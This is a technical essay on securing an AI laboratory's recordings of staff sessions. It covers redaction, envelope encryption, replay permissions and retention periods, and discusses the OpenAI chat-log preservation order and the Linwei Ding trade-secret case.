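The 64 weights printed in the invented session are decimal numbers, and a job log is full of similar ones, including error rates, learning rates and test scores. A scanner that covered every number with four decimal places would hide the weights but also make the log useless.

Comparing the numbers with the real weights would also be hard. If most of a model's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, rounding to four decimals leaves about 2,000 possible values. With 7 billion weights, each value would occur millions of times, so a single match would not show that a number came from the model. Several numbers in the right order could identify a matrix, but the scanner would need a searchable copy of the weights to check them, and the laboratory would have to protect that copy too.

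Research ideas are even harder to redact automatically. The invented message "Code at 30%, only for the last fifth of the run" contains no name, number format or password that a scanner would recognise. A language model could look for sentences that report a research result, but it would also have to determine whether the result was already public and whether it mattered, which even the laboratory's own staff may not know yet. Covering the project's name would not help much, since a competitor could test the recipe without it.

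The laboratory should set access to this kind of material based on its origin rather than its content. A job log can have the same access list as the checkpoint the job loaded, and a screen recording of a notebook can have the same access list as the notebook's project. These rules will restrict access to a lot of harmless text, but they don't rely on software to identify sensitive research content.

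### Redaction before storage and the loss of evidence

A recorder can redact a session before saving it, or save everything and redact the secrets when somebody opens the recording. Screenpipe's April filter takes the second approach. It redacts the text that an AI assistant receives from a search but leaves the stored screenshots unchanged, so a thief who copies them can still see any secrets they show.

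Redacting recordings before storage protects better against theft but cannot be undone. Suppose an engineer prints a storage key and a checkpoint later disappears. If the recording shows only a black box, investigators know that she printed something secret, but not which key to revoke or what it opened. False detections can also destroy evidence. Presidio marked something on 15 of the 31 clean screenshots in Beaumont's test, and in a real recording each mark might cover a file name or command that investigators need.

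A dishonest employee who knows the redaction rules could hide incriminating material by making it look like something the software removes. The laboratory therefore shouldn't let staff change the rules for their own sessions, and the recorder should log when and why it covered something.

For credentials, the laboratory can avoid most of this conflict by having the recorder replace each key with a label calculated from the key and a secret number that only the security team holds. If a key later turns up in a theft, the team can calculate its label and search the recordings for it to find out who displayed the key and when. A thief who steals the recordings learns nothing useful from the labels, because without the secret number they can't calculate labels for likely passwords and look for a match.

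Labels don't work for an unreleased model's answers or for a research note, because investigators may need to read the text itself to judge what someone took. Removing the text before storage would protect the ideas in it, but the laboratory would then be unable to tell whether those ideas had leaked.

A laboratory should therefore mask the credentials it can recognise before it stores a recording, and keep the rest of the recording. Staff who only need to see why a job failed can use a more heavily redacted copy, while the fuller original stays encrypted and very few people can open it. If the recorder signs its files, as Okta's does, it should sign the original and the redacted copy separately, because any redaction would invalidate the original's signature.

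## Encrypting recordings and limiting who can replay them

Even after a laboratory masks the credentials it recognises, its recordings contain the unreleased model's answers, the researcher's note and any credentials the scanner missed. Encryption hides these from someone who gets the file without the decryption key. Anyone with permission to replay the recording can still see them, so the laboratory also has to limit who has that permission.

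Teleport, HashiCorp's Boundary, Session Manager from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Okta Privileged Access are current products that do this. All four record staff working on servers, so they resemble a laboratory's own recorder more than most of the systems that leaked do.

### Envelope encryption for one session

If a laboratory used one key for every recording, a single theft would expose them all. Envelope encryption gives each recording its own data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key held elsewhere. The master key usually stays in a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and uses them on request. It could protect the hour from 10:00 to 11:00 in the invented session like this:

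1. At 10:00, the recorder generates a random 256-bit data key, K. The KMS encrypts ("wraps") K with the master key, M, and the recorder saves the wrapped copy, W.
2. The recorder cuts the session into one-minute chunks and encrypts each one with K before saving it. The calculation includes the chunk's number, so playback fails if someone has changed the order.
3. At 11:00, the recorder erases K from its memory and uploads W with the encrypted chunks.
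4. That afternoon, someone uses the storage key from an unfamiliar address. A security analyst asks to see what was on screen from 10:07 to 10:12, and two colleagues approve.
5. The replay server sends W to the KMS, which checks that the server may use M, unwraps K and logs the request.
6. The replay server decrypts five chunks, shows them to the analyst, erases K and writes its own log entry.

If mᵢ is minute i of the recording, the storage holds

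W = Enc(M, K) and Cᵢ = Enc(K, i, mᵢ).

A thief who copies the storage gets W and all 60 chunks, but not K or M, and can't read any of them. The replay server's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "event": "recording_replay",
  "time": "2026-11-12T14:32:08Z",
  "recording": "session-4471",
  "chunks": "8-12",
  "reviewer": "analyst-07",
  "approved_by": ["lead-02", "lead-05"],
  "reason": "Storage key used from unknown address"
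}
```

The analyst saw five minutes, but the server briefly had the key to the whole hour. If the recorder had changed K every ten minutes, the server would have needed only two of the six keys.

Envelopes also reduce the work of replacing the master key. Re-encrypting 10,000 recordings of 500 megabytes each means processing 5 terabytes, but their wrapped keys take about 60 bytes each, so the KMS can rewrap them all by processing 600 kilobytes. Rewrapping does not help if a thief already has the old master key and copies of the old wrapped keys. Some systems don't rewrap. Teleport, for example, keeps each replaced key so that staff can still replay older recordings, and the old key needs protection for as long as those recordings exist.

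### A recorder that cannot read its own files

A recorder has to encrypt all day but doesn't need to decrypt. Public-key encryption can separate the two abilities, because anyone with the public key can encrypt but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The laboratory gives the recorder the public key and keeps the private key in the KMS. Once the recorder has wrapped K with the public key and erased its own copy of K, it cannot recover K.

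An intruder who takes over the recorder at 11:05 therefore can't read the 10:00 session. The intruder can still watch every session from then on, because the recorder receives the content unencrypted.

Teleport's *Encrypted Session Recordings* describes a form of envelope encryption that uses 4,096-bit RSA key pairs and a padding method called OAEP. RSA on its own could not encrypt a recording. With a common setting for OAEP, such a key can encrypt at most

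512 − 2 × 32 − 2 = 446 bytes

at a time. That is plenty for a 32-byte data key but less than a quarter of the text on an 80-by-25 terminal screen.

Teleport can encrypt session recordings, and the recording mode determines where. In the asynchronous modes, the server or proxy that records the session encrypts each event before writing it to its own disk. In the synchronous modes, it sends each event straight to Teleport's central Auth Service, which encrypts the events before storing them. The Auth Service also decrypts every recording for replay, so an intruder who controlled it could probably read the whole archive. By default, Teleport keeps the keys in its own database, but customers can move them to a cloud KMS or a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without releasing them.

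The permissions on the KMS matter as much as the type of key. HashiCorp's sample policy for Boundary's storage account allows the account to read, write and delete files, and to both generate and decrypt data keys. Boundary needs to read the files for playback, but anyone who stole the account's credentials could read old recordings too. A stricter design would use one account that can only add recordings and another that can only read them.

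### Disk, server-side and pre-upload encryption

Vendors use "encrypted" for three different arrangements. With disk encryption, the machine decrypts data for any program running on it. With server-side encryption, the storage service encrypts each file on arrival and decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it. With encryption before upload, the storage service receives only encrypted data and has no key.

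| Threat | Disk encryption | Server-side encryption | Encryption before upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk | Safe if the key is elsewhere | Safe if the key is elsewhere | Safe |
| The database is open to the internet | Readable | Readable, unless access also requires permission to use the key | Safe |
| Too many staff can read the storage | Readable | Readable, unless access also requires permission to use the key | Safe, unless they can also replay recordings |
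| A storage administrator is malicious | Readable | Depends on who controls the key | Unreadable, but the administrator can delete it |

Disk encryption addresses only the first threat, so it would not have helped DeepSeek. Server-side encryption is much better when the customer controls access to the key separately from access to the storage. An employee added to the wrong storage group by mistake then gets an error when she tries to open a recording, because she has no permission to use the key. This protection disappears if the laboratory gives both permissions to the same large group.

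Encryption before upload is the strongest of the three, but it makes recordings hard to search, because the log store cannot read the text to find every session that mentions a certain file. The laboratory can leave the time, account and machine name unencrypted so that staff can at least find the right session. File names that reveal what the research is about, such as "long-context-fix", should stay encrypted.

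### How the four products handle keys and replay

Only Teleport clearly offers encryption before upload, and customers have to turn it on.

| | Teleport | Boundary | AWS Session Manager | Okta Privileged Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where recordings go | Local disk or cloud storage | The recording machine's disk, then cloud storage | Amazon's file storage or log service | The gateway's disk or cloud storage |
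| Encrypted before upload | Optional | Probably not | No, but the storage encrypts them by default | No |
| Who holds the keys | Teleport or the customer's key service | The customer's key service | AWS or the customer's key service | Whoever runs the storage encryption |
| Who can open a recording | Users whose role allows it | Boundary users with permission, and anyone who can read the storage | Anyone who can read the storage | Anyone who can read the storage |
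| Where an opening is logged | Teleport's audit log | Boundary's audit log or the storage log | The storage log | The storage log |

Boundary's entry is marked "probably" because HashiCorp's documentation is ambiguous. *Data encryption in Boundary* lists a key for "encrypting data and checking the integrity of recordings". But *Read a BSR file* describes the stored message files as raw session data and invites developers to write tools that read them, without mentioning decryption. The simplest explanation is that the recordings rely on the storage service's encryption. A laboratory can check by copying a recording from storage and trying to read it without the keys.

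Even if Boundary encrypts the content, some details about each session are readable. According to HashiCorp's *BSR file data structure*, every recording includes a plain file that names the user, the server and the login account.

According to HashiCorp's *Session recording*, Boundary saves all the data that passes between the user and the server, including file transfers, so sending 50 megabytes creates a recording of about 50.1 megabytes. If a researcher copied a 14-gigabyte checkpoint through Boundary, the recording would contain a second copy of the complete weights. The laboratory should block large transfers through recorded connections or protect the recordings as strictly as the checkpoint.

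One AWS Session Manager setting sends logs only to encrypted storage, and AWS's *Logging session data using Amazon S3 (console)* recommends leaving it on. A separate setting, "Enable KMS encryption", protects data as it travels between the server and the user's computer, according to AWS's *Turn on KMS key encryption of session data (console)*. Its name could lead an administrator who turned on only this second setting to believe wrongly that the stored logs were encrypted.

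Session Manager also cannot log what people do over SSH or port forwarding, because it only carries the encrypted traffic, according to AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging*. These sessions therefore leave no transcript for an attacker to steal or an investigator to review.

Teleport and Boundary have their own replay permissions, and Teleport also logs each access to a recording, according to its *Audit Events and Records*. Session Manager and Okta leave customers with ordinary files, so customers have to set the storage permissions and turn on logging for reads. Boundary's customers need to do this too. HashiCorp warns that people can read, change or delete the stored recordings without going through Boundary, and Boundary's audit log would not show that.

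### What signatures and write-once storage add

Encryption does not prove that a recording is genuine. Filippo Valsorda, who created the file-encryption tool age, points out that anyone can replace an encrypted age file with a different one, even though nobody can modify the original. With public-key encryption, a forger needs only the public key to make a file that decrypts normally.

Signatures solve this problem. HashiCorp's *Validate the integrity of session recordings* describes how Boundary calculates a checksum (a short value that changes if the file does) for each file in a recording, then signs the list of checksums with a private key made for that recording. If someone removes a minute from the session, the checksum no longer matches, and they cannot sign a corrected list without the private key. Okta replaces its signing keys roughly every 24 hours, which limits how many files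 a thief could forge with one stolen key.

Signatures don't help detect a missing recording if someone deletes the recording and its signature together. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. According to Pomerium's *Session Recording Storage*, the product writes each recording once and never changes it, so that recordings work with the strictest settings of cloud storage services. Teleport says its list of recordings comes from a separately stored audit log, so a deleted recording should still appear in the list.

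None of this keeps a recording secret, and a signature helps a thief prove to a buyer that the stolen material is real. Write-once storage can also make a leak worse, because if the laboratory finds a page of weights in a recording, it cannot delete them until the lock expires. Encryption therefore matters more for locked recordings than for ordinary ones.

### Who should be able to replay a recording

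AU-9, a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to protect audit information from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the control's text in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. NIST also lists stricter additions, which FedRAMP requires only for some classes of service.

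| Addition to AU-9 | FedRAMP classes that require it |
|---|---|
| Write-once hardware | None |
| Storage on a separate system | D, the strictest |
| Cryptography to protect integrity | D |
| Only some privileged users manage logging | C and D |
| Two people approve moving or deleting records | None |
| Read-only access for chosen users | None |

Most of these additions, including the cryptography, protect evidence from tampering. The two-person rule covers moving and deleting a record but not reading it. An AI laboratory should extend that rule to replay, because a reviewer can steal a research idea by reading a record once.

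NIST's control on session audits, AU-14, requires the organisation to define who may record or view a session and in what circumstances, and to develop the practice with legal counsel. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's advice to also consult privacy and civil liberties officials. No FedRAMP class requires AU-14, so a laboratory that records its staff has to write most of the rules itself.

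The people who run the recorder should not be able to replay recordings, and the reviewers should not be able to change or delete them. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* reproduces NIST's reason for separating the roles, which is that privileged users who are under audit may interfere with the logging or alter the records. In an AI laboratory, the separation also keeps operators from collecting research ideas from everyone else's sessions.

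Software permissions alone may not enforce this separation. According to Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries*, a customer who hosts Teleport can run its administration tool with full permissions on the computer that runs the Auth Service. One of the tool's commands downloads and decrypts recordings, so anyone who can log in to that computer could replay them, whatever their official role. If the keys are in a separate KMS, the laboratory can compare the KMS's log with Teleport's, and any key unwrapped without an approved replay should raise an alarm.

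Staff also don't routinely need to replay their own sessions, which Teleport's preset "access" role allows. This access is a risk even though they have already seen the content, because an intruder with the researcher's account could replay her morning session and find the storage key she cleared at 10:12.

For everyone else, access should be temporary. Teleport's paid version can require a reason and two approvals before someone gets a role, and can remove the role after a set time of up to 14 days. A laboratory could create a role that allows replay and grant it only with approval, for at most two hours at a time. NIST suggests rotating the approvers so that two people are less likely to collude.

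Some recordings need tighter limits than others. Citrix's *Place access restrictions on recordings* describes how administrators can block colleagues with read-only access from viewing selected recordings. A laboratory could apply this restriction automatically to any session that loaded a checkpoint.

Broad default access is a common problem, as Meta's misconfigured permissions showed. Grafana's software for replaying website visitors' sessions lets everyone with the basic Viewer role watch them by default. Each role holds this permission separately, so even a careful administrator who removes it from Viewers could easily overlook that Editors and Admins still have it.

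### Exports, thumbnails, search indexes and summaries

These rules apply to the original recording, but reviewers and software make new copies. Teleport decrypts recordings as people download them, so anyone who gets the downloaded file can read it. Boundary can convert a recorded remote-desktop connection into an ordinary video file. A laboratory should let most reviewers watch recordings only in a player, and treat each export as a separate request. Delinea's *Downloading Session Recordings* describes such a process, in which reviewers need permission and must enter a comment before downloading. Neither measure stops a reviewer from photographing the screen.

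Thumbnails should have the same access list as the video, because a chart or slide title might still be legible in them. They do reveal less than the video. Shrinking a screen from 1,920 pixels wide to 320 reduces text 20 pixels high to about three pixels, which is too small to read.

AI summaries are smaller still but can reveal more. After a session ends, Teleport can send the session's text to an OpenAI model or to Amazon Bedrock, which writes a summary and rates the risk. The feature is off by default. Customers can also route the text through other software, such as LiteLLM, the library that attackers tampered with twice in 2026. They can instead run a model on their own machines. A laboratory should do this, because otherwise another company receives the text that the laboratory encrypted.

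Anyone who can open a Teleport recording can also read its summary. But Teleport also puts a short description of the session in its audit log, which customers can forward to their security-monitoring software. In Teleport's example, the description is about a suspected theft of credentials. For the invented session, it might be "Found that changing data order fixes long-document failures", which would reveal most of the researcher's idea to everyone who can read the monitoring system.

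Summaries do improve security, because an analyst who can dismiss 95 out of 100 sessions from their summaries has no reason to open those 95 recordings. Summaries are less reliable for finding theft of weights, because Teleport by default does not summarise sessions larger than 200 kilobytes. Printing a whole weight matrix takes 151 megabytes, so a session in which someone did this would get no summary. The laboratory should treat an unusually large session as a warning in itself.

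A search index of session summaries needs the same protection as the summaries, because it is another copy of their content. In Teleport's *Session Recording Search*, a model converts each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that staff can search in ordinary language. A thief couldn't read the vectors directly, but could make vectors from guesses, such as "changed the order of the training data", and see which sessions come closest. Search results should also include only sessions that the user may open.

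People can also find new uses for summaries. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* offers them for productivity monitoring as well as security. If managers start reading summaries to judge how hard people work, many more people will have access than just the investigators the laboratory made the recordings for.

### Whether a recording adds risk when someone already saw the screen

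Someone could object that locking a researcher's recording would not stop her from leaking its contents, because she has already seen everything in it and could write down the idea or photograph the weights.

That is correct for her own session, but the recording exposes it to other people. If a laboratory records 50 researchers for five hours a day, 220 days a year, its archive grows by 55,000 hours a year. Each researcher saw only 1,100 of those hours and has forgotten most of the details, but a thief with one unrestricted reviewer's account can search the whole archive. It may also contain things that nobody saw, such as text that scrolled past too quickly or a file that was transferred through a recorded connection.

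The objection is stronger for a small team. If a recorder covers only three engineers who can all copy the weights anyway, and only their equally trusted manager reviews the recordings, they add little risk. The laboratory would still need to keep the recordings from outsiders.

### Opening recordings quickly in an emergency

Limiting who can replay recordings can slow an investigation. In the Okta case, the thief used BeyondTrust's session cookie within 30 minutes of the upload. If two approvers take 40 minutes to answer a replay request, an attacker may have finished before the analyst sees the recording.

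But many urgent steps don't require a replay. If someone uses a storage key from an unknown address, the on-call engineer can cancel the key immediately, then use the unencrypted details to find out who was working, when and on which machine. The recording helps explain how the key leaked, but that explanation can usually wait an hour.

Some cases can't wait for approval, such as an ongoing large transfer from the weights server when nobody knows which account started it. The laboratory can allow one on-call analyst to open a single recording without approval, for one hour, while the system immediately alerts two senior colleagues, who review the decision the next day. A dishonest analyst could misuse this exception, but the two colleagues would be alerted. NIST makes a similar exception to its two-person rule when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety.

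Teleport's synchronous modes can also interrupt work, because they end a session if Teleport cannot record an event. This is good for access to weights, since nobody can work there unrecorded, but during a network failure it could disconnect the engineers trying to fix the network. Asynchronous recording lets them continue, and with encryption turned on, an intruder cannot read the files waiting on the server's disk.

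Teleport warns that if its Auth Service runs on several machines, some replays will also fail unless every machine has the same keys. A laboratory should open a harmless test recording every month, using the normal approval process, to check that the keys work and the approvers respond.

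## How long to keep recordings

If a thief gets past the encryption and the replay limits, the loss depends partly on how many old recordings the laboratory still has. A shorter retention period (how long a recording is kept) reduces what can be stolen, but also gives investigators fewer recordings to search.

### How many working credentials a store holds

Suppose r credentials a day enter the store, each works for L days after the recording, and the laboratory keeps recordings for T days. A credential recorded more than L days ago no longer works, and one recorded more than T days ago is no longer there. A thief who copies the whole store therefore gets about

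r × min(L, T)

usable credentials, where min(L, T) is the smaller of the two periods. With two new credentials a day, the results are:

| Credentials work for | Recordings last for | Usable credentials in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 365 days | 180 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 |
| 1 day | 30 or 365 days | 2 |

If credentials expire after a day, the retention period doesn't affect this count. But an average lifetime can hide a few keys that never expire. If nine in ten credentials last a day and the tenth works indefinitely, a year of recordings holds 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 365 ≈ 75 usable credentials, and a month holds about 8. GitGuardian retested keys from 2022 and found that long-lived keys are common, so a short retention period is a useful second defence.

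The formula overcounts if researchers print the same key every day. It also covers only a single theft of the whole store, not an intruder who stays and reads new recordings as they arrive, as the intruder in the Okta case did.

### Why retention matters more for ideas and weights

The same formula works for research ideas, but L is then the time until competitors find the same idea or a better one. Suppose the laboratory's recordings capture one valuable result a day, and each result stays useful to a competitor for 18 months. A year of recordings then holds 365 useful results, and a month holds 30. The laboratory can't shorten L, so it can reduce this number only by deleting recordings sooner.

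A checkpoint captured in a recorded file transfer stays useful for as long as anyone wants to run the model. Keeping recordings for a long time also lets a thief combine sessions, for example by taking a probe from one and finding out from another which model it fits.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of copying articles to train its models. The Times and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs of user conversations to see how often the model reproduced their work. The logs aren't recordings of OpenAI's researchers, but the case shows that a court can override an AI company's deletion schedule.

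The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had a 30-day retention policy for temporary chats and API outputs. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to preserve all the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without a court order, and the publishers had argued that it was deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, Wang told OpenAI in *Order* (2025) to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. This included chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete.

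OpenAI (2025) asked Wang the next day to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. She refused, but left room for another request. At a hearing on 27 May, she tried to reassure OpenAI that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

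In a formal objection on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) called the order unprecedented and said the record contained no evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the deleted chats might differ from the ones OpenAI kept, and the surviving logs alone could mislead the court.

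The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025, after 136 days. Their agreement, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A chat that an American user deleted in June might therefore still have been stored in October. OpenAI also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

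### The 20 million logs and the dispute in 2026

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers and argued that handing over all 20 million would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

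*When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), from Data Privacy and Security Insider, explains that Wang thought three safeguards were enough: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting how the parties could use the evidence through a protective order. She also thought that chats without the publishers' content were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. By then, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), Wang had ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, so another group of lawyers and experts would have access to them.

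The publishers received the first version of the logs on 15 December, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, but put off a decision on penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

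The publishers asked for penalties again in July. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals. They want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to have the jury told about the deletions. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence.

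On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What a legal hold would mean for research recordings

A legal hold is a duty to keep records for a lawsuit or investigation, and it overrides normal deletion. For example, if a publisher threatens to sue a laboratory over its training data, a laboratory that normally deletes screen video after 30 days may have to keep recordings of researchers choosing that data, because they could be evidence. In US federal courts, the duty begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. If a company permanently loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court remedy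 the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

If the hold covered every recording, the laboratory's store would grow from 30 days of material to 90 within two months. If the recordings captured two credentials a day, each valid for 90 days, the number of usable credentials in the store would rise from 60 to 180. If credentials expired after a day, that number would stay at two. Research results would still accumulate, and at one valuable result a day, a hold that lasted as long as the Times case has so far would leave more than 1,000 in the store.

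A narrow hold is much safer, but the laboratory must be able to find the relevant sessions. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. The publishers now say this was false. A laboratory that can't separate relevant recordings from the rest may have to keep them all. The laboratory should label each session with its project, machine and time, so that lawyers can select the work on training data and leave out, for example, a month of debugging network cards.

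The laboratory may also have to show the recordings to an opponent, possibly a competitor. Earlier in the Times case, OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single controlled room in San Francisco. A laboratory could propose the same for its recordings, so that no copies leave the building. This arrangement can make the evidence harder to use. The publishers complained of repeated disruptions, including one in which OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine.

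### How long the Google thefts went unnoticed

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a good argument for keeping some records longer. Ding stole files describing the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Google discovered most of the copying in logs of his network activity, which are similar to the event records a laboratory would keep.

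The dates of the thefts and their discovery come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding began copying confidential files |
| 2 May 2023 | The main period of copying ended |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding copied more files, which Google soon detected |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding assured a Google investigator that he did not intend to leave |
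| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigned |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google searched his network history and found the earlier copying |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicted him |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicted him |

The March 2024 date is from the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The verdict covered seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August 2026, the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s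 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google found the earlier copying 587 days after it began and 241 days after it ended. If Google had deleted its logs sooner, its search on 29 December would have found much less.

| Logs kept for | Earliest log still available | Share of the main copying period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 September 2023 | None |
| 180 days | 2 July 2023 | None |
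| One year | 29 December 2022 | 36% |
| Two years | 29 December 2021 | All |

Google must already have had the older logs on 8 December, when its investigator spoke to Ding about the new copying. The indictment mentions no search of those logs until three weeks later, after Google learned that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Long retention helps only if someone searches the old records, so a laboratory should search an employee's full history at the first sign of copying.

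Ding's case shows that a retention limit of 90 days, or even a year, can be too short. One prosecution cannot show how long such thefts usually go unnoticed, because companies may deal with quickly discovered cases privately, and thefts that nobody notices never reach a court.

### Keeping different records for different periods

Google's search used records of activity, and the indictment mentions no screen video of Ding's work. A laboratory can therefore keep its most revealing recordings for a short time and its event records for much longer. These periods would be a reasonable start:

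| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Screen video, keystrokes, printed text and agent transcripts | 30 days |
| Event records of who opened what, when, and how much data moved | Two years |
| Sessions flagged for an investigation or lawsuit | Until the case ends, with a review every 90 days |

The laboratory of 50 researchers in the previous section records 55,000 hours a year. With a 30-day limit, it would hold about 4,500 hours at any time. Printed text should have the same limit as video because it contains the same keys and answers and is easier to search, though teams are tempted to keep it for years because it takes up so little space.

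For the invented session, the event record might show that the researcher's account read 14 gigabytes from checkpoint 212 at 10:04. It should leave out the numbers she printed and use a project number instead of the file name "long-context-fix". Two years of such records would not contain the training change itself, but they would still reveal who worked on what, so they need protection too.

An investigator who starts after six months will therefore know that the researcher opened the checkpoint but not what she printed from it. To reduce this loss, the laboratory can automatically flag sessions with unusually large transfers and preserve the last 30 days of video when someone resigns. Ding resigned 24 days after the December copying, so such a rule would have saved any video of that day, but nothing from the main period. Security staff who review samples of video also need to do so within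 the 30 days.

The laboratory should also limit flags. If it flags one session in five and never clears the flags, it adds 11,000 hours a year to its archive. It should move flagged sessions to a separate store with its own keys and very few readers, so that normal deletion can continue everywhere else.

### Deleting a recording by destroying its key

Deleting a video from storage doesn't delete its backup copies, and removing one session from a year of backups is slow. With envelope encryption, the laboratory can instead destroy the recording's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. NIST calls this cryptographic erase.

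Deleting the wrapped key from the main store is not enough if the backups contain another copy of it, because the master key can still unwrap that copy. The laboratory can solve this by using a new master key each month:

1. Throughout March, the key service wraps the data key of every recording with the March master key.
2. At the end of April, the laboratory finds the March recordings that are under hold and rewraps their keys with a separate master key.
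3. The key service destroys the March master key, including any backups of it. Nobody can then decrypt the other March recordings.

Under this schedule, a recording from 31 March would last 30 days and one from 1 March would last 60. Daily master keys would make the retention period more exact, but there would be more keys to manage. The key service may also delay deletion. Amazon's waits seven to 30 days before deleting a master key, in case the customer made a mistake.

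Destroying an encryption key also works on write-once storage, where the laboratory can't delete the file itself. But an unreadable file doesn't satisfy a law or contract that requires the laboratory to keep the record, and destroying the key to a recording under legal hold destroys evidence.

The method does nothing to decrypted copies, such as exported videos, search indexes, summaries and training data, or to a data key that a thief has already unwrapped.

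The Times case is an example of how easily such copies accumulate. The publishers learned that OpenAI had a separate internal dataset of 78 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI answered that these were copies of conversations from the same source as the 20 million, not new data. That may make the dataset redundant as evidence for a court, but a laboratory that deleted its original recordings would still have the copies in the second dataset.

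Each export, summary and dataset should carry the recording's identifier and deletion date. To check for copies that deletion missed, the laboratory can type a made-up phrase into a harmless session, destroy the session's encryption key on schedule, and then search for the phrase in its indexes, summaries and shared folders.

### The legal minimum periods

None of three commonly cited rules requires an ordinary AI laboratory to keep video of its research sessions for a fixed time.

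| Rule | Minimum period | Does it apply to research sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| AU-11 in NIST SP 800-53 | No fixed number; the organisation chooses | Only if a law or contract requires the laboratory to follow it, or if it chooses to |
| PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards | 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available | Usually not, unless the research systems handle card data or can affect its security |
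| EU AI Act | Six months for automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | Usually not, because the logs come from the AI system and not from a recorder watching staff |

AU-11 requires an organisation to keep audit records long enough to support later investigations and meet its other record-keeping duties. A government contract may specify the retention period. Otherwise, the laboratory could apply AU-11 to its event records and set a much shorter period for video.

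PCI DSS covers audit logs for systems that store, process or transmit card data, and for systems that could affect their security. This probably includes the laboratory's billing system, but should not include the training servers if the laboratory keeps them on a separate network.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws can change the period. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but it classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk. If a laboratory used an AI tool to review its session recordings and judge how staff in Europe behaved, it might have to keep that tool's own logs for at least six months. Those logs could quote the recordings, so the laboratory should make sure they store identifiers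 instead of text.

European data-protection law lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose for processing it requires, but sets no fixed period. A laboratory that keeps screen video of its European staff for a year would have to explain why a shorter period, such as 30 days, was not enough.
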